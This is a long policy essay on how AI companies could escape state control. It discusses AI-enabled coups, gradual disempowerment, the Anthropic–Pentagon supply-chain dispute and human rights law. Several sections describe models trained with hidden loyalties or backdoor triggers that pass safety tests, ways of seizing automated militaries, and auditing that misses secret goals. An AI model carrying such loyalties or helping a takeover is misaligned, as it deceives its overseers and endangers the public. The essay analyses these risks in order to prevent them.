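Officials can be too close to an industry, or involved in a takeover themselves, so the public should also be able to see what the companies have agreed. The companies could publish the terms and minutes, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. The exemption could also expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. Felstead recommends similar limits for any pause that Congress permits.

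## When companies outgrow the states meant to regulate them

Every way of holding an AI company to human rights, including government supervision of safety agreements, assumes that the government is stronger than the company. A court order, an EU fine or a forced sale of a cloud business achieves nothing if the company can ignore it. No company can do that today. If a frontier developer defied a federal judge, marshals could enter its offices and its banks would freeze its accounts. Transformative AI could change this, because much of a state's power comes from things that AI might replace or AI companies might control.

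### What makes a company obey

A state's power over companies comes mainly from its tax revenue, police and army, staff, information, and ability to shut companies out.

States pay for regulation with taxes, many of them on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that about 60% of US output has gone to labour for over a century. If a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, and AI then doubles output while wages shrink, the government will collect a smaller share of output in tax.

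| | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| After | 20 | 180 | 6 | 27 | 33 |

The government has more money than before, but taxes on profits now supply over 80% of it, up from 25%. If a few AI companies earn most of those profits, they can put the budget at risk by threatening to move abroad. Still, data centres are hard to move and the government can raise the tax on profits, so this dependence probably weakens a home state less than it first appears.

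Companies have no armies, and a home state can send police to switch off a data centre. Ghana cannot do that to an American developer whose data centres are abroad. Even a home state loses some of its advantage if its drones, communications and military planning run on a company's software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including backdoors, instructions that insiders add, and hacking. Hacking is especially attractive because the attacker may gain control of the weapons instead of only disabling them. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), AI makes a state more capable but leaves its leaders dependent on the companies that supply the technology.

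The people who carry out orders can refuse them. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for them, and the coup collapsed. Company staff sometimes refuse too. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. But an AI system that flies the drones or writes the software may do whatever its operator tells it to.

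A state also needs to understand what it is regulating. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. An official might then ask a company's model how to regulate that company. The model could give a slanted answer even if no one at the company intended it. If the company has a rival, checking the answer against the rival's model would help.

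Exclusion means cancelling a company's contracts, withdrawing its licences or banning its products. It works if the state can manage without the company, and the US government tested this on Anthropic in 2026.

A home state with several AI suppliers and data centres in its own territory still has most of these powers, but a country that rents its AI from abroad has already lost many of them, without a coup or anything illegal.

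### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what happens when a person who wants to seize power no longer needs many helpers, and they describe three mechanisms. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, also discussed the paper in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

The simplest way for a leader to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems loyal to that leader. An order to arrest the opposition now passes through hundreds of officers and clerks, any of whom could refuse or warn a journalist. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever was at the top, the order would meet no resistance. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

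Hidden loyalties offer a company a better opportunity. Its chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. The army could then buy the model, put it into its drones, and find out too late that it follows someone else's orders. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a loyalty planted once could pass from one generation of models to the next.

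A developer can already hide a loyalty in an AI model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code if its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws if they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, a trigger like that is far simpler than a plan to take over a country, so the experiment does not show that a hidden loyalty would work in a takeover.

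The third mechanism is exclusive access. The leaders of an AI project could keep its most capable model for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. A small group would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that nobody else could hire or question. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the project is. Open models are only three months behind today, but if AI speeds up AI research, the same lag could mean a much larger gap in ability.

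Political scientists generally define a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the government, so a company acting alone would not qualify. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies that test to AI and concludes that a group of AI systems can contribute to a coup, but that their coordination alone cannot make an event a coup. Democracies now also tend to decline in another way, as an elected leader gradually takes more power. A law that covered only military takeovers would miss most of the ways officials and a company could work together to take power.

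The argument about coups has gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly argues that concentrated power does not amount to permanent disempowerment unless someone can explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues meet that standard for loyal AI, which would replace the people who would have refused to take part. Their explanation is weaker for exclusive access. Rivals a few months behind might notice and respond, and armies buy equipment slowly. Even a brilliant plan needs physical force, so a company without soldiers or robots would have to take over somebody else's.

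### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it, a process they call gradual disempowerment. At its end, people could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they might be unable to meet even their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly, though less visibly, because governments and companies need them to work, pay taxes and fight. For instance, rulers who needed educated workers built schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think such investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become similar.

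Competition would push companies and countries in this direction. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose to one that did not, and countries might fear losing to their rivals in the same way. Workers would stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take, which would make them even easier to replace. Companies could then use their growing profits to persuade voters and politicians to allow more automation. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

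Companies could gain power over a state without any single step violating a human right, so human rights law would be poorly suited to detecting the change. Courts would still sit and elections would still take place, but officials would follow advice that no one could check, and a protest or a strike would put little pressure on the government.

Davidson takes the risk of coups seriously, but in his essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he is sceptical of the scenario in the title. He thinks the convincing versions of it depend either on AI that does not do what its owners want or on a few people gaining extreme power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. He also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are selfish and make mistakes, and a well-aligned system might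 govern better.

Part of this dispute is about ownership. If people own the AI and collect its profits, they can pay other AI systems to look after their interests, so they would not necessarily lose their influence if they lost their wages. But ownership depends on a state that enforces it. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who cannot work to replace a lost pension.

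People could keep formal powers such as titles and votes while AI systems made the decisions, much as the British government still does many things in the king's name although he decides almost none of them. But British kings lost much of their power in open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and his son James II fled the country. People losing power to AI systems might also fight.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which he considers sociologically implausible. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause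 upheaval before the technology itself does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.

Jedlička is right that people will resist, and the lawsuits and statutes of 2026 are early signs of it. But at least for the later stages, he does less to answer the claim that resistance will stop working. Strikes depend on employers needing workers, and uprisings have often depended on soldiers refusing to shoot. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that these conditions will disappear, it matters a great deal whether people resist in the next few years or in twenty.

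### When the state commands the company

A government that completely controls AI companies could be as dangerous as a company that its government cannot control. It could order the companies to monitor its critics, and their AI systems would obey it more loyally than any ruler's staff ever has. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department is the best test so far of whether a developer can refuse a government's demands.

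In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told it to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop both limits, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this account from the appeal court's opinion.

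Two courts have since disagreed, though about different legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not label Anthropic a security risk, order federal agencies to cut ties with it, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

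On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

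On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had not reported a decision on the petition by early December.

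The government didn't wait for the courts to finish. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So a state can still exclude one of the strongest AI developers in the world, but replacing it took even the Pentagon, which had other suppliers to choose from, about seven months.

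The government has a good argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and an army cannot plan an operation if a supplier may veto it. Katsas's worry that a supplier might alter its model is a milder form of the worry about hidden loyalties. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and the government is usually the first to decide what the law allows. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, but American courts do not apply it directly.

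Anthropic's own limit was narrower than human rights law in one respect. It covered only the mass surveillance of Americans, but foreigners also have a right to privacy.

It would be better for Congress to write limits on military and surveillance AI into law, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary could change them alone. Until it does, companies that refuse military demands provide some of the check that soldiers used to provide by refusing orders. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling puts other companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If that risk deters them from refusing, the check disappears.

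### When a company's act is the state's act

If Anthropic had agreed and the government had used Claude for mass surveillance, the surveillance would have been the government's own act. Responsibility is harder to assign if the company does the watching. The standard rules are the International Law Commission's (2001) articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, but courts treat most of the rules on attribution as customary law.

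General Comment No. 24 lists three situations in which a company's conduct counts as the state's own, all taken from these articles. Article 5, on governmental authority, applies to a company only while it exercises that authority. In the Commission's example, a railway company's use of its police powers is an act of the state, but its sale of tickets is not.

Article 8, on instructions and control, can apply even when no law authorises the arrangement and the task is not a governmental one, but control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for all their abuses because it lacked effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Funding or threatening a developer does not by itself make a government responsible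 for everything the developer does.

| Conduct | Is it the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A statute lets a developer's model decide welfare claims | Yes for those decisions, under Article 5, but not for the developer's other business |
| An intelligence agency tells a developer to search users' messages | Yes, under Article 8 |
| A developer with a large army contract leaks patients' records from another product | No, though the state still has a duty to protect the patients |
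| A developer plants a hidden loyalty in a model, and police drones that use it attack a crowd | Probably not for the planting; the police may have to answer for the attack |
| A company overthrows the government and replaces it | Possibly, under Article 10 |

Under Article 10 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if an insurrectional movement becomes a state's new government, its earlier conduct is attributed to the state. Nobody has tested whether this rule applies to a company. If it did, the state would owe compensation for the company's takeover, and the people who had lost power to the company would fund that compensation.

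### Which rights a takeover violates

Both Covenants open with the same article, which says that all peoples have the right of self-determination and "freely determine their political status". A company that ruled a country without its people's consent would deny them that right. Because the article is in both treaties, it binds China as well as the United States. But the Human Rights Committee does not hear individuals' complaints under it, because it considers the right to belong to peoples.

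Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen a right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine elections. Individuals can invoke this right, but only against a state of which they are citizens, so Ghanaians would have no Article 25 claim against the United States if an American company came to dominate Ghana's politics. Governments may also suspend Article 25 in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, if the measures are strictly necessary, and the leaders of a takeover would very likely declare such an emergency.

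Article 5 of the Covenant also helps against a company that invokes its own freedoms, because it gives no "State, group or person" any right to act with the aim of destroying the rights of others. A developer could not, for example, cite free expression to defend a propaganda campaign that was part of a plot to do so.

These rights have little force after the event. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras within a week of the 2009 coup, but the new leaders stayed in office until the next president took over in January 2010. A country that controlled the world's best AI would have much less to fear from suspension.

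### What law could do before a takeover

Under the duty to protect, a state that knows how a takeover could happen should take reasonable steps to prevent it. No court has held this about AI, but legislatures can act without such a ruling, and Davidson and colleagues recommend several measures.

A law could make it a crime to train a model to serve someone secretly, and require developers to record who changes a model and to let outsiders audit it. Auditors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty depend on what they are allowed to see. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An audit law should therefore give inspectors access to the weights and the training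 data. Even with that access, inspectors could miss a hidden loyalty, because real conspirators would hide their work more carefully than researchers in an exercise.

Developers could also train AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as soldiers must. This would restore part of the check that automation removes. But someone has to tell the AI what the law is, and leaders who have captured the legislature can change the law. Safety researchers also worry about any system that resists the people in charge of it. An AI that refuses an order and reports it to an independent body seems safer than one that actively resists.

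Frontier AI laws in California and elsewhere already protect some whistleblowers, and the European Court of Human Rights has protected staff who reveal wrongdoing, including an employee of a Luxembourg accounting firm in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Reporting to a regulator is useless if the regulator's superiors are involved in the wrongdoing, so the law should also protect staff who go to a court, a legislative committee or, if those fail, the press. These protections will help less if AI does most of a developer's work and few employees are left to notice wrongdoing.

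Exclusive access has a more direct remedy. If the executive uses a powerful model to plan and to draft laws, the legislature, the courts and the public auditor could have a right to use the same model. That would let them check the government's work without anyone having to publish its weights. Hacking and weapons abilities are harder to share safely, so only a few vetted teams should have access to them.

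Finally, governments can avoid giving any one company control over everything they would need to stop a takeover. Rulers have long divided their forces among an army, a police force and a palace guard. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies the same idea to computing and adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to block every way of recovering. A government should therefore want the smallest group of companies that could block them all, which mathematicians call a minimum hitting set, to be large. For example, if it has three ways to regain control and each needs both a cloud and a model, no one company should supply a cloud or model that all three depend on.

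| Way to regain control | Cloud company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Military command | A | X |
| Police communications | B | X |
| Emergency payments | C | X |

Using three cloud companies does not stop developer X from blocking all three routes alone. If the police move to a model from developer Y, X needs an accomplice, either Y or cloud company B. If the payment system then moves to developer Z, at least three companies have to take part. The extra suppliers cost money, and each gives hackers another way in. If the police use Y and the other two services use X, a merger of X and Y gives one company control of all three routes again, without anyone in government deciding to change the arrangement. Merger law does not ordinarily check for this.

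## The dispute between rights advocates and AI safety researchers

Rights advocates and AI safety researchers both want governments to restrain AI companies, but they rarely work together, and some on each side think the other's whole approach does harm. Rights advocates deal mostly with harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance. Safety researchers try to prevent catastrophes, including AI that escapes human control.

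Academics are split in much the same way, between AI ethics and AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and about 95% hardly did. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. The attacks came more often from ethics papers and the attempts at connection from safety papers.

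### Why rights advocates object to talk of extinction

*Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, a 2024 essay by the international digital rights group Access Now, contains most of the rights advocates' objections. The group complains that regulators waste their energy on "science fiction risks that will never materialize" while surveillance and online abuse of women continue. It blames the growing influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. In its view, this suits companies that want to avoid strong regulation.

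"Never" was too strong. Experts still dispute the risk of extinction, but regulators have had to deal with a real loss of control since the Hugging Face break-in.

In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the industry, argues that warnings of extinction benefit AI companies by making their products look all-powerful. It says this image attracts investors, supports the idea of an arms race with China and reduces the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. The institute adds that this image leads people to treat technical specialists as the experts on everything and to overlook nurses who know what a hospital needs or parents who object to facial recognition in schools.

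Part of AI Now's case was that the technology is much weaker than its makers suggest, which was easier to believe in early 2025 than it is now. The rest doesn't depend on that, because a company can profit from frightening claims about its product even if they are true. But it is hard to show that the warnings caused the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed caused the worry. It also accepts that executives who promote self-regulation while resisting laws could distract from present harm. As for the motives of those who warn, organisers of a 2023 statement on extinction risk pointed out in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for the industry.

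### The charge of utilitarian thinking

Access Now also calls the effective altruists' approach "radically utilitarian" and incompatible with human rights. A utilitarian adds up benefits and harms across everyone, so a large enough total gain can justify seriously harming a few people. Rights are meant to prevent some of those harms even when the total gain is large.

If there is a 0.1% chance of extinction, or 8 million expected deaths, and reading everyone's private messages would reduce that risk by one hundredth, the expected saving is 80,000 lives. By that arithmetic, the surveillance looks justified, as would almost any other intrusion, because so many people are at risk. A human rights court would ask whether a law authorised the surveillance, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the harm to privacy was proportionate. It might still allow some monitoring, but not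 solely because the possible disaster is so large.

The disagreement is real, but it doesn't divide the two sides as neatly as Access Now suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it oversimplifies to treat all safety researchers as committed to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. A person can also worry about extinction for the sake of people now alive. Druzin and colleagues build their legal argument on the right to life, which they call the core right from which the others flow.

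### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated to what extent AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

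The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows whether they did.

| Study | What people rated about immediate harms | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
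| 2 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The only fall, in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 and did not reappear in the third and largest study. In that study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

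The experiment suggests that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses. But the participants came from a paid survey platform and saw a handful of headlines once, not years of coverage. They could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends its hearings on one subject has less time for others. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in treating the distraction claim as refuted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more reasonably concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

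The evidence about institutions is mixed. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed to AI safety research. That is a lot of money for a small field, but it does not show that the funder would otherwise have spent it on discrimination. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, 2,874 papers were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, so safety had not crowded ethics out of the conferences. (They left out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily.)

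Legislation gives rights advocates a better case. California's SB 53 leaves out discrimination, and the EU's code of practice is stricter about catastrophes than about fundamental rights. But California also passed a law in 2025 to protect users of companion chatbots, particularly children, so working on catastrophic risk did not stop the same legislators from acting on harm to users.

### What safety researchers find missing

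Few safety researchers have written about human rights law. Their objections mostly concern regulation in general, so readers must infer how they apply to rights. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes closest to a direct reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, because people had asked him to stop discussing catastrophe for the sake of human rights. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet because they might draw attention away from child labour.

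Bengio is mainly concerned with what a system can do and whether it has dangerous goals, while the rights agenda is largely about how systems are used. Access Now, for example, wants the UN to identify and prohibit applications that are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. A ban on uses does little about an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use. This is a good objection to a list of banned applications, but it is weaker against the state's duty to protect life, which already covers the licensing and running of dangerous activities.

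Speed is another point of dispute. Bengio notes that legislation, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to establish, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts. Türk's reply, in effect, is that much of the law already exists. At a UN meeting on AI in 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he called international human rights law "a binding legal framework". It does bind states, but enforcement is slow, as the Cisco suit and the case about toxic waste near Naples showed.

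Safety researchers also want a rule for unlikely disasters. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had called warnings of such disasters fearmongering, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. Bengio answers that AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, 5%, is not tiny. Human rights law has no agreed way to weigh how bad an outcome would be against how likely it is, either in the Guiding Principles or in the European cases on the right to life.

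Finally, Bengio argues that an AI treaty needs a way to check compliance, which is difficult because software is easy to change and hide. He discusses building controls into advanced chips so that they run only code approved by an authority that countries have chosen together. Human rights law can include inspections, though few of its treaties provide for routine ones. Under a protocol to the Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, international experts can visit prisons and police cells in the countries that have joined. The United States and China have not joined.

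Some people have tried to combine the two approaches. *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022), a post on an effective altruism forum, asked whether lawyers could follow the example of climate litigation. Druzin and colleagues later attempted roughly that. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, proposes training AI to predict whether a court-like body would find that a planned action violates human rights, and to refrain if so. But existing case law is mostly about what governments may do, so the body would have to decide many questions about private conduct that courts have never considered.

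### A floor without a ceiling

The historian Samuel Moyn has a different complaint, which applies even if every government obeys human rights law. In *Are human rights enough?*, he imagines that one man, Croesus, owns everything. Croesus hates torture and poverty, so he gives everyone food, health care and even holidays. Moyn argues that human rights don't forbid this arrangement, because they guarantee the poor a minimum but don't limit how much the rich can own.

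AI could make a figure like Croesus more realistic. Suppose that, in the dominance scenario, AI triples world output to about $350 trillion a year and a few owners collect nearly all of it. Generous owners could pay each of the world's 8 billion people $10,000 a year for $80 trillion, less than a quarter of the total. Everyone might then have an adequate standard of living, and a human rights committee would have little to criticise in the distribution of wealth.

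Human rights law has slightly more bearing on concentrated wealth than Moyn suggests. Both Covenants forbid depriving a people of its own means of subsistence, and citizens have a right to genuine elections, which would be hard to hold if one person owned every newspaper and paid everyone's income. These rules protect people against domination, but neither limits how much anyone may own.

The law professor Gráinne de Búrca (2018), in *Shaming Human Rights*, calls Moyn's account "peculiarly one-eyed". She argues that discrimination and poverty are hard to separate. Activists who work on race in the United States, for instance, treat police violence and unemployment as related problems. The Ghanaian claimant's case supports her, since a ruling against discrimination would also restore an income. De Búrca adds that many human rights defenders have died opposing corporate power, and that Moyn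 points towards socialism without explaining how it would avoid the oppression of earlier socialist states. Her reply defends the human rights movement well, but it does not identify a right that would stop Croesus.

Moyn does not want to abandon human rights, but he compares them to a hammer in a job that needs other tools, namely strong states and high taxes. He thinks governments built welfare states in the mid-twentieth century partly because they feared organised workers and communism. AI could end that fear by making strikes harmless, so the time to limit the concentration of wealth would be before then.

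### Where the two sides have moved closer

Rights advocates and AI safety researchers agree most about concentrated power. Frederike Kaltheuner (2024) of AI Now told a UN consultation that the concentrated AI market creates new human rights risks, such as nations depending on a few suppliers. She warned that offering poorer countries computing credits from the dominant companies could make this worse. Safety researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry about the same companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second with 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so these are leading concerns but far from a consensus.

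Some rights advocates and AI safety researchers have also agreed on the need for red lines. Bengio signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and so did Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending free expression. In October 2025 Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, joined Bengio in signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Türk, the current High Commissioner, called for red lines in a speech that also asked for attention to jobs, democracy and the environment, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

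Safety campaigners have a practical reason to welcome that combination. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Who should decide

Rights advocates and safety researchers still differ over whose judgement counts. Access Now wants human rights defenders and affected communities involved from the beginning, not as a "tick the box" afterthought. At the UN meeting where Türk spoke, Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, said she wanted to speak for Kenyan gig workers managed by algorithms, and mentioned the visa difficulties African participants had faced in getting there. Most safety proposals give the leading role to technical evaluators, because few other people can tell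 whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Bengio wants elected governments, not chief executives, to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and he wants civil society on the boards of AI companies. These proposals come fairly close to what rights advocates ask for. But a community can hardly judge a test of a model's weapons knowledge if the details are kept secret to avoid helping attackers, and a government could use the same excuse to hide a discriminatory system.

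The problem is most acute with controls built into chips, because an authority that can use them to stop a dangerous model from running could also stop one that dissidents rely on. Choosing the authority jointly would make abuse harder, but people it refused would still need published rules and an independent appeals body. Rights lawyers have long experience designing both, and safety researchers have so far thought much less about them than about the chips.
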